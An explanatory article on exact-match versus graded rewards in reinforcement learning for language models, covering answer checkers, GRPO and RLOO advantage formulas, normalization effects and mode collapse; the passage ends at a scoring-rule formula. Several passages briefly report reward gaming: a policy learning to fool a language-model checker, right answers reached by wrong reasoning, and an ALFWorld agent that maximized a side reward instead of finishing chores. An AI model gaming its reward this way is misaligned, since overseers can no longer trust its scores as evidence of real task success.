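# Graded and exact-match rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

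## How a language model is trained by scoring its answers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader assigns it a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually apply reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The designer can reward only answers that match a reference (an exact-match reward) or give higher rewards to answers that come closer to it (a graded reward). This choice affects which answers the trained model tends to produce, and studies comparing the two options have found conflicting results about which works better.

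The most common setting is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each response against something fixed in advance, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a public recipe for training open models, introduced the term. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit the method's spread to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The method is appealing partly because the check costs little to run and needs no human annotator.

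### One training step

During training, a language model writes several responses to the same prompt. The responses differ because the model draws each token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at random from a set of probabilities. Each complete response, including the reasoning and the final answer, is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. If the correct answer is 100, a group of four rollouts might end in 100, 100, 101 and 200. A program extracts each final answer, compares it with the reference answer, 100, and returns a reward. The training algorithm then changes the model's internal weights slightly, so that rollouts above the group's average reward become more likely and rollouts below it less likely. The process repeats with the next prompts. For example, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) sampled 16 rollouts per question and put 32 questions in each batch in *Reinforcement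 Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*.

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* defines this as "a rule for choosing outputs". More exactly, the policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over all the responses it could give. Training moves probability from some of those responses to others.

Xiao and colleagues split each rollout into a solution *s*, which is the reasoning, and a final answer *a*. For the question "what is x if 2x + 3 = 7?", *s* is the algebra and *a* is 2. The reward depends only on *a* and the reference answer. This is called an outcome reward, whereas a process reward scores the intermediate steps. The algorithm still uses the reward to raise or lower the probability of the whole rollout, including *s*.

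Large training runs mix several kinds of reward. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, a maths answer gets 1 or 0 depending on a check with SymPy, a software library for symbolic algebra. A response to a list of instructions gets 1 only if it satisfies all of them. For chat, a second language model scores the response from 0 to 1. For code, the developers tried both a graded reward, equal to the percentage of tests passed, and an all-or-nothing reward, which was 1 if the program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

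### Token loss, exact match and equivalence

A model can "match the reference" in three different senses, and only two of them involve a reward.

Token-level cross-entropy is the usual loss in supervised training, the stage that normally comes before reinforcement learning. Here the model generates nothing of its own. The trainer feeds it the reference text and reads off the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If the reference is 100 and each digit is one token, then

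loss = −log p(1) − log p(0 | 1) − log p(0 | 1, 0)

The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the reference tokens, not on how it divides the remaining probability among other tokens. Suppose the reference answer is 100. One model is certain of the first two digits but assigns the last digit a probability of 0.6 for 0 and 0.4 for 1, so when sampled it outputs 101 four times in ten. A second model is certain of both zeros but assigns the first digit a probability of 0.6 for 1 and 0.4 for 2, so it outputs 200 four times in ten. Both models have a loss of −ln 0.6, about 0.51, although the first is off by 0.4 on average and the second by 40.

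The pair 101 and 200 comes from *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, in which Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) train language models to predict quantities by writing them out as tokens. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025), a paper on scoring images, gives a single-digit version in which cross-entropy penalizes 1 and 9 equally when the target is 2.

Trainers can change the loss to reduce this problem. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) describes one variant that spreads part of the target over neighbouring numbers and another that penalizes each wrong numeric token by its distance from the right one. Either would distinguish 1 from 9. With one token per digit, neither distinguishes 101 from 200, because each has a single digit that is off by one. Chen and colleagues object to token-level penalties in general because such penalties act locally and miss the size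 of the whole number. A third variant works across the sequence of digits, but it runs several times slower than ordinary cross-entropy.

Exact match scores the model's own output once it is complete. In the strictest version, a program compares the output with the reference answer and returns 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. Both 101 and 200 earn 0, so exact match, like cross-entropy, does not distinguish between them.

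An equivalence check converts both answers to a common representation and tests whether they mean the same thing, so 0.5 passes against a reference of 1/2. Researchers choose between string comparison and an equivalence check according to the task. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses plain string comparison for HotPotQA, a set of factual questions, and an equivalence checker called Math-Verify for maths problems. An equivalence check accepts more forms of a correct answer but gives no partial reward for a close one, so the term exact-match reward covers both methods. The reward is 1 if the final answer equals the reference or passes a check of equivalence to it, and 0 otherwise.

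A graded reward can take intermediate values, which rise as the answer comes closer to the reference or to full success. Chen and colleagues wait until the model has written the whole number, convert the tokens into a numerical value, and use the negative squared error as the reward. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 101 scores −1 and an answer of 200 scores −10,000.

| Final answer (reference 100) | String comparison | Equivalence check | Negative squared error |
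|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |

If the correct answer is 100, a graded reward on a scale from 0 to 1 might give 101 a score of 0.9. A wrong answer that scores well above zero is a near miss. Which answers count as near misses depends on how the reward measures closeness. The number 99 is as far from 100 as 101 is, but a reward that counted matching characters would rank 99 below 200 because 99 shares no digits with 100.

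### Finding the answer and recognising it

In practice, a program has to extract the model's answer from the surrounding text before comparing it with the correct one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this method "simple but brittle" for maths.

The checker in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) shows the usual steps. It searches the rollout for an answer inside a "boxed" command, the typesetting command that marks a final result. If it finds none, it takes the last number in the text. SymPy then tests whether the extracted answer equals the reference, and if this takes more than five seconds, the checker compares the two strings instead. Each fallback can change the verdict. If the correct answer is 100 and a rollout with no box ends "the total is 100, up from 80 last year", the checker extracts 80 and marks the answer wrong. SymPy is most likely to run out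 of time on long expressions, which are also the ones a model can write in the most ways, so the string comparison can reject a correct answer.

The way a checker extracts answers can have a large effect on scores. When the *Tulu 3* developers tested models on MATH, a set of competition problems, they found that models often ignored the requested answer format. They replaced one extraction pattern with three, and reported scores rose by up to 10 points in some cases, with no change to any model. These scores came from evaluation, but the same kind of checker is commonly used in training too. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the reference answer had to be wrapped in a box before parsing, because parsing it bare could alter the expression.

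The checker may reject a correct answer even when it has the right piece of text. Xiao and colleagues give the example of the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". The responses "No", "Quantum physics is not deterministic." and "No, quantum physics is not deterministic; it is probabilistic." are all correct, and the third is arguably the best. A typical rule-based checker gives the first a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0, the same as for "Yes".

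Many of the questions people might want to train on are free-form, like this one. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of mathematical exam questions, and 45.4% of exam questions drawn from many subjects, had a single-term numerical answer that rules could verify.

Rule-based checkers reject some correct answers even in mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on responses to problems from four maths training sets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. They can reject 0.5π when the reference answer is 90°, or "180 minutes" when it is "3 hours". Wrong rejections became more common as the models generating the answers became stronger, which Huang and colleagues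 attribute to the harder problems that only strong models solve.

*TinyV* (2025) found that over 38% of the responses a rule-based checker had marked wrong were in fact right, and it traces most such errors to ordinary words in the response or the reference answer. This figure is a share of the rejected answers, whereas the 14% that follows from Huang and colleagues' average is a share of the correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the 38% figure and gives its own example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3.

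Some failures have even more trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve the meaning by construction, so every rejection was certain to be an error. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of cases. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures in the library's default configuration, which would accept an expression and then reject the same expression with a full stop after it. Models do not produce such variants in equal proportions, so these percentages can be used to compare checkers but not to estimate how many training rewards are wrong.

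Xin also found the opposite error, a checker that accepted wrong answers. It counted two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in ten thousand. It correctly rejected 101 when the reference answer was 100, but from 10,000 upwards it accepted every answer that was off by one, so 10,001 earned the full reward for a target of 10,000. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) notes that a tolerance is legitimate where limited measurement precision or sensor noise makes exact equality meaningless. Such a reward falls between exact and graded, because it accepts near misses but gives them the same credit as the right answer, and gives no credit to anything outside the tolerance.

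Wrongly rejecting correct answers during training lowers the model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, once with a rule-based checker alone and once with a small language model re-examining the answers the rules had rejected. The average score over six maths benchmarks was 55.0 with the rules alone and 57.3 with the second check. Gupta and Joshi list a study with a similar gap, in which fixing the wrong rejections raised the score from 51.8 to 54.5. However, the policy can learn to write things that fool a language model used as a checker. When a graded reward outperforms an exact one, part of the advantage may come from giving some credit to correct answers that a brittle checker had rejected.

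### Two questions

Even if a better checker solved all of these problems, an exact-match reward would still ignore how wrong a wrong answer is. If a group's four answers are 101, 103, 150 and 200, each one earns 0, and the update doesn't favor any of them. A distance reward would rank them by how close they are to the correct answer. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for another service that the company is retiring, recommends "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because gradual scores help the optimizer detect which changes matter. It reports no experiment to support this advice, which assumes that a closer wrong answer is better. That is usually true for a price forecast or a click on a screen. In a counting problem, though, an answer of 101 may come from one slip in the last line or from a wrong method that happened to give a nearby number. So the first question is what rewarding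 closeness adds, on which tasks, and what drawbacks it has.

A reward that depends only on the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it, whether the reward requires an exact match or grades the answer by its distance from the correct one. In its fine-tuning guide, OpenAI warns developers to make their tasks "guess-proof", since a model can guess the correct answer despite incorrect reasoning. Su and colleagues explain that trainers mostly accept this risk because nobody has a dependable way to judge individual steps, especially when there are no reference steps to compare them with. When the final answer is right, the update reinforces the whole rollout, so any bad steps in it also become more likely.

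## How exact and graded scores change the model's weights

A training step converts each reward into a small change to the model's weights, using a formula called the policy gradient. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy writes rollout *y* in response to prompt *x*. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that probability fastest. The algorithm multiplies this direction by a number that depends on the reward, and averages the results over the group:

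weight change ∝ average of (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here *r* is the rollout's reward and *b* is a baseline, typically an average reward. Subtracting the baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value, as long as the baseline does not depend on the rollout. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so *r* − *b* multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability. The formula uses only the reward's value, so the reward can come from either a string comparison or a numerical distance.

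### Two ways to compute an advantage

The number that multiplies the gradient is the advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, computes it for rollout *i* as

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) tested for training on human feedback, compares each rollout with the others in its group and does not divide:

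A_i = r_i − mean reward of the other rollouts

The two baselines look different but are nearly the same. As Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show, the RLOO advantage equals r_i minus the full group's mean, multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size. A slightly different learning rate would cancel that factor. The division by the standard deviation is therefore the difference that matters. A variant called Dr. GRPO keeps GRPO's group mean and drops the division. (Full GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, which does not affect the examples below.)

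Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the four answers in a group are 101, 110, 150 and 200. A simple graded reward is max(0, 1 − error/100), which falls linearly from 1 for a correct answer to 0 for an answer off by 100 or more. Its mean over this group is 0.5975 and its standard deviation is 0.391.

| Final answer | Exact-match reward | Graded reward | GRPO advantage (graded) | RLOO advantage (graded) |
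|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 110 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | −1.53 | −0.80 |

The four zeros from the exact-match reward produce no update. With the graded reward, the update makes 101 and 110 more likely and the other two less likely, although all four answers are wrong.

If every error were ten times smaller, the answers would be 100.1, 101, 105 and 110, and their graded rewards would be 0.999, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. GRPO's advantages would be the same as before: 1.00, 0.77, −0.25 and −1.53. The RLOO advantages would shrink tenfold, to 0.052, 0.040, −0.013 and −0.080. The answer 110 gets a reward of 0.90 in both groups, but it is the second-best answer in the first group and the worst in the second, so its advantage changes from positive to negative under either algorithm.

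### Groups that teach nothing

If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so GRPO's formula for the advantage gives 0/0. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the reward has no effect on the model's weights. With an exact-match reward, this happens whenever the answers are all wrong or all right. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the probability of this in a group of G rollouts is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

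At a success rate of 1%, 16 rollouts all fail about 85% of the time (0.99 to the power of 16). Sixty-four rollouts still all fail 53% of the time, and it takes 299 to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Bay and Yearick estimated how common such groups are on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of 8, 44% of problems would give no signal, compared with 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and solved 7.2% on every attempt.

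One remedy is DAPO, a 2025 training method that discards every group with equal rewards and samples new prompts until the batch is full. But the model has already used computation to write the discarded answers, as *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out. Other methods try to avoid this waste by selecting prompts before the model writes anything. GRESO uses the rewards from earlier passes through the data to predict which prompts will give equal rewards, and skips them. *LEEPS* (2026) deliberately includes some prompts whose usefulness is still uncertain. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that the GRPO gradient is largest for prompts the model gets right half the time, which makes them ideal for an exact-match reward.

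All of these methods move training towards questions that the model sometimes answers correctly, which is sensible when there are plenty of them. But a question that the model always fails contributes nothing until training on other questions raises its success rate above zero. If the developer cares about these harder questions, choosing easier ones helps only indirectly. A graded reward can provide a signal on the hard questions themselves, as long as some of the model's wrong answers are closer to correct than others.

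### Starting from almost no successes

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this with a deliberately artificial task. The model had to produce one particular film quotation about a box of chocolates, 68 characters long. The sparse reward was 1 if the output contained the quotation and 0 otherwise, with a deduction of up to half for extra text. The graded reward was

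max(0, 1 − D/n)

where *D* is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the target, and *n* is the length of the longer of the two strings. An output that left off the last word and the space before it would need 4 insertions, and would earn 1 − 4/68, or 0.94.

Clay and colleagues also controlled how likely each model was to produce the quotation before reinforcement learning began. They started from an unmodified model, from a version with supervised training on the quotation, and from a version trained to avoid it. They then measured success over 10,000 samples. The unmodified models gave these results:

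| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The graded reward made the most difference to Qwen3-1.7B, which initially produced the quotation about once in 200 attempts. With 16 rollouts per group, only about 7% of its groups would have included a success at the start. Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps, but it succeeded often enough for the sparse reward to work on its own.

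Neither reward helped Qwen3-8B or any of the models trained to avoid the quotation. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces, but the quotation experiment supports only the narrower claim that an edit-distance reward can help models that already succeed occasionally. Even among those, it helped two models with similar starting rates by very different amounts. One plausible reason for the failures is that edit distance gives some credit to any text with the right letters in roughly the right order, so a model can improve its score without getting any nearer to writing the quotation.

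Qwen3-1.7B, given supervised training on the quotation, reached 98.7% with the sparse reward but did worse with the graded one. Clay and colleagues suspect that edit distance gives too little incentive to produce the exact string once the output is close. In the example above, adding the missing word would raise the reward by only 0.06.

### When rewards are nearly equal

Rewards that differ only slightly can slow learning almost as much as identical ones. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound on the gradient of the expected reward for a single prompt:

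gradient size ≤ 6 × L × γ × s^(2/3)

*L* is the maximum output length, γ measures how sensitive the model's next-token scores are to its weights, and *s* is the standard deviation of the reward over the responses the model might give. If *s* falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a model can perform very badly and still have almost no gradient. This happens when it assigns nearly all of its probability to responses that are about equally bad, because shifting probability among them hardly changes the expected reward.

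Such prompts were common in three of the seven text-generation datasets that Razin and colleagues examined, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Poor exploration could also explain the slow learning there, since a model that never samples a good response cannot reinforce it. To rule this out, they built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on the inputs where the model started with nearly equal rewards. Supervised training on the correct labels quickly reached a high reward on those inputs.

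Raising the learning rate did not help in the text experiments, because it enlarges the update from every prompt, so the weak updates stay just as weak relative to the others. A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning worked much better. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. Supervised training on as little as 1% of the examples, for 40% of the usual steps, led to 96% of the reward reached after a full supervised phase.

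The same logic applies to the spacing of a graded reward's scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compressed the reward that served as their true measure of quality, so that it ranked all responses in the same order but separated them less. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using RLOO. The compressed reward improved true quality much more slowly than several reward models that often ranked responses wrongly but spread their scores more widely. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward's variance and −0.28 with its ranking accuracy on the model's own outputs. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, including the compressed one, which has perfect accuracy by construction and lowers the second correlation. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where true quality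 levelled off sooner under the imperfect rewards and could start to fall.

The choice of scale therefore matters for a distance reward. The reward 1 − error/100 separates the answers 101 and 110 by 0.09. If the designer replaced 100 with 10,000, perhaps to give some credit to very large errors, the gap would shrink to 0.0009. This would make the RLOO update from the worked example 100 times smaller but leave the GRPO update unchanged.

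### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Multiplying all of a group's rewards by a constant multiplies their standard deviation by the same constant, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that scales exact-match rewards up or down for each prompt, which had no effect until this division was removed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that in a group of two, only the sign of the reward difference matters. The better rollout gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.9 or by 0.0001.

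Because of the cancellation, partial credit can push the model as hard as full credit when no rollout in the group fully succeeds. Suppose four rollouts earn 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.087, and the first rollout's advantage is 1.73. If that rollout had earned full credit of 1, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, but the advantage would still be 1.73.

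The low reward for a partly correct rollout does matter when the same group contains a fully correct one. Rewards of 1, 0.2, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1.70, −0.24, −0.73 and −0.73, so the partly correct rollout becomes less likely. But full successes are rare on hard prompts, so most groups that produce an update will have none.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that GRPO can ruin a training run by scaling up small differences in reward. The task was ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a model completes chores by typing commands. Success earned a reward of 10 and failure earned 0. Wang added a small reward, with a coefficient of 0.1, for improvements in how accurately the model predicted what it would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, rewards varied only because of this addition and a small penalty for invalid commands, and GRPO scaled that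 variation up to full size. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 49.5% success without the extra reward but only 1.0% with it, because it had learned to stay in predictable situations without completing the chores.

Reducing the coefficient to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help. Success ended at 1% or below in both cases, and the largest advantages in failed groups stayed between about 7 and 9. The software pooled every step of every attempt, which allows larger values than a group of four does. Removing the division restored success to 51.6%. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed partly restored it, to 39.6%.

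Wang's extra reward measured something other than closeness to success, so the collapse came partly from rewarding the wrong thing. But a control run suggests that amplification also does damage by itself. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, which the model could not exploit, success fell to 23.4%. Without the division, the prediction reward didn't help, and the model did about as well without it, at 52.6%. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

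Random variation is a more general problem for graded rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division makes updates disproportionately noisy for prompts whose rewards vary little. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results with scores from a learned reward model, which are dense and noisy, but made little difference with exact-match rewards in maths. The arithmetic would suggest this, because exact-match rewards within a group differ only between right and wrong answers (if the checker is reliable), so there are no tiny differences to magnify.

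With exact-match rewards, dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick show that, with the division, the update for one prompt is the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by a contrast between the right and wrong rollouts. Without the division, the standard deviation in this product is squared. In a group of 16 rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.5 with eight successes and 0.24 with one. If the contrasts are equal in size, the evenly split group therefore moves the model about twice as far as the group with one success if the algorithm divides, and about four times as far if it does not.

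The division gives hard prompts relatively more weight, which can be useful. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems, each represented by a single adjustable probability of success. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. A real language model shares its weights across problems, so the gap could be quite different. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters trained for 80 steps on grade-school maths scored 52.6% with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO. The difference between the methods was no larger than the variation between runs.

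Dropping the division can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the correct format. Over five runs, the model used the correct format an average of 76% of the time with the division and never without it, while its accuracy was about the same. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the division is useful because it adapts the step size to each prompt.

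The choice of algorithm can therefore affect a comparison between exact and graded rewards. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a graded reward sped up early learning much more under GRPO than under RLOO. They suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards amplified partial credit while full successes were scarce.

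*TreeRPO* (2025) proposes a compromise for graded rewards, dividing each reward's difference from the group mean μ by μ(1 − μ). This stops the algorithm from magnifying small differences in the middle of the scale. Two rollouts with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of about ±0.02, where GRPO would give them ±1. The change helps much less near the ends of the scale, where μ(1 − μ) is close to zero. In the worked example, making the errors ten times smaller would reduce the best answer's advantage only from 1.63 to 1.02. A poor answer that scores 0.2 in a group with three zeros would still get an advantage of 3.2, compared with 4 for a fully correct answer in its place.

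## Which answer each reward favours when the model is uncertain

A model often cannot work out the exact answer from its prompt. The guess that earns the most on average then depends on the reward.

Suppose a training set contains ten questions that the model cannot tell apart. The correct answer is 0 for four of them, 10 for three and 11 for the other three. Given only the prompt, the truth is therefore 0 with probability 0.4, 10 with probability 0.3 and 11 with probability 0.3. If the model gives the same answer to all ten questions, it gets these results:

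| Answer | Exactly right | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Within 1 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 6.3 | 66.3 | 40% |
| 6.3 | 0% | 5.0 | 26.6 | 0% |
| 10 | 30% | 4.3 | 40.3 | 60% |
| 10.5 | 0% | 4.5 | 44.3 | 60% |
| 11 | 30% | 4.7 | 48.7 | 60% |

An exact-match reward favours 0, the most probable answer (the mode), even though 0 is wrong 60% of the time and is off by at least 10 whenever it is wrong.

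A reward that falls in proportion to the absolute error favours the median, 10. Raising the answer slightly reduces the error for true values above it and increases the error for the rest, so it raises the expected reward only when more than half of the probability lies above the answer. 60% lies above 9 but only 30% lies above 10, so the expected reward is highest at 10.

Squared error favours the mean, 6.3. The expected squared error of any answer equals its squared distance from the mean plus the variance of the truth, and the model's answer does not affect the variance. So 6.3 is the best answer under this reward, even though it is never correct and misses by more than 3 on all ten questions.

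A reward that accepts any answer within a tolerance of the correct one favours the answer with the most probability within that distance. With a tolerance of 1, every answer from 10 to 11 covers both 10 and 11 and succeeds 60% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.5, only 10.5 covers both. With a smaller tolerance, no answer covers both, so 0 is the best answer again.

The scale of a graded reward can have a similar effect. No error in this example reaches 100, so the reward max(0, 1 − error/100) decreases linearly with the absolute error and favours 10. Replacing 100 with a number below 1.5 would make the reward steep enough to favour 0, as exact match does, because 10 would earn too little when the truth was 11.

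The best guess depends on what the answer is for. The mean may suit a shop deciding how much stock to order, but it is useless as the answer to an arithmetic problem. Chen and colleagues sample several answers from the model and take their mean or median, depending on the error measure. This lets the user choose how to combine the answers after training, but only if the answers still vary.

### Why rollouts become alike

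Training on a reward for each separate answer tends to remove this variation. A policy's expected reward is the average of its answers' expected rewards, weighted by their probabilities. This average cannot exceed the highest expected reward of any single answer, so the policy maximizes it by always giving that answer.

In the example, a model that answered 0, 10 and 11 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would represent its uncertainty perfectly, but it would be right only 34% of the time, compared with 40% if it always answered 0. Under squared error, its average penalty would be 53.2, twice the penalty for always answering 6.3, because the variance of its answers adds to the variance of the correct answer.

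Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that neither better exploration nor a more accurate reward would prevent it, because the collapsed policy is the one that maximizes the objective.

Many tasks have several answers that deserve full reward, such as different programs that pass every test. Dymetman (2026) observes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that an exact-match reward then gives the same expected score to a policy that always writes one correct response and a policy that varies among all the correct responses. The objective therefore allows variety, but training updates still tend to reduce it.

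Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified policy with one adjustable score per answer. They showed that the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

p₁A₁ − p₂A₂

where *p* is an answer's probability and *A* is its advantage. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.5. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5, so the rate is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The more common answer pulls ahead although both earn the same reward. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but between equally good answers it should be gradual. As the wrong answers disappear, the advantages of the correct ones fall towards zero and the drift slows down.

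Random sampling also pushes the model toward a single answer. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a similar simplified policy, that small enough REINFORCE or GRPO updates make the policy settle on one answer with probability 1, unless the objective penalizes moving away from the starting model.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each rollout's reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer. If three rollouts out of four give one correct answer and the fourth gives a different correct answer, the first three each receive 1.33 and the fourth receives 4. In theory, each answer's probability then settles in proportion to its reward. In a grid world with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one region even with a bonus for randomness, whereas the modified version found all four. Proportionality is less attractive with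 a graded reward, because an answer that scored 0.99 would keep almost as much probability as a fully correct one.

Loss of variety matters most when a user samples many answers and can check them. Dymetman cites several studies in which exact-match training improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, for large *k*. In some cases, pass@k fell below the starting model's.

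### Staying close to the starting model

A common way to preserve variety is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much their probabilities differ. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy is

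π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the formula. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. Rearranging this condition gives the result. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

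In the example, suppose the starting model gives 0, 10 and 11 with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their expected exact-match rewards are also 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers 0 about 64% of the time, and 10 and 11 about 18% each. With β = 0.01, it answers 0 more than 99.99% of the time. The penalty preserves some spread, but the amount depends on β as well as on how uncertain the truth is, so the resulting probabilities are not reliable estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct.

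The formula also shows that exact-match and graded rewards differ when the prompt does determine the answer. Suppose the reference is 100 and the starting model answers 101 twice as often as 100. With an exact-match reward and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives 100 about 11,000 times as often as 101. With a graded reward of 1 for 100 and 0.99 for 101, the optimal policy still gives 101 about 1.8 times as often as 100, because the difference in reward is too small relative to β to change the starting model's preference much.

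Exact match multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the optimal policy keeps the starting model's proportions among them. However, *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that variety falls in practice. Dymetman suggests this happens because a real model can only approximate the optimal policy. He gives an example with three correct outputs and two wrong ones. One policy is 93% correct and spreads its probability much as the starting model did. Another is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When β is small enough, the second policy scores higher because its extra accuracy outweighs the penalty.

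A larger penalty coefficient β preserves more variety but restricts learning. In planning experiments, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety declined continuously without the penalty, and that the penalty preserved some of it but lowered training accuracy. Some recent training recipes omit the penalty.

### Rewarding a spread of numbers

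A different approach is to change the reward so that reporting uncertainty honestly scores highest. Statisticians have long used proper scoring rules for this purpose. These rules score probabilistic forecasts so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, apply one of these rules to a group of rollouts. Their method, Distribution-Aware Reward (DAR), treats the numbers in the group as a forecast and scores them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

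CRPS = average distance from the answers to the truth − ½ × average distance between answers

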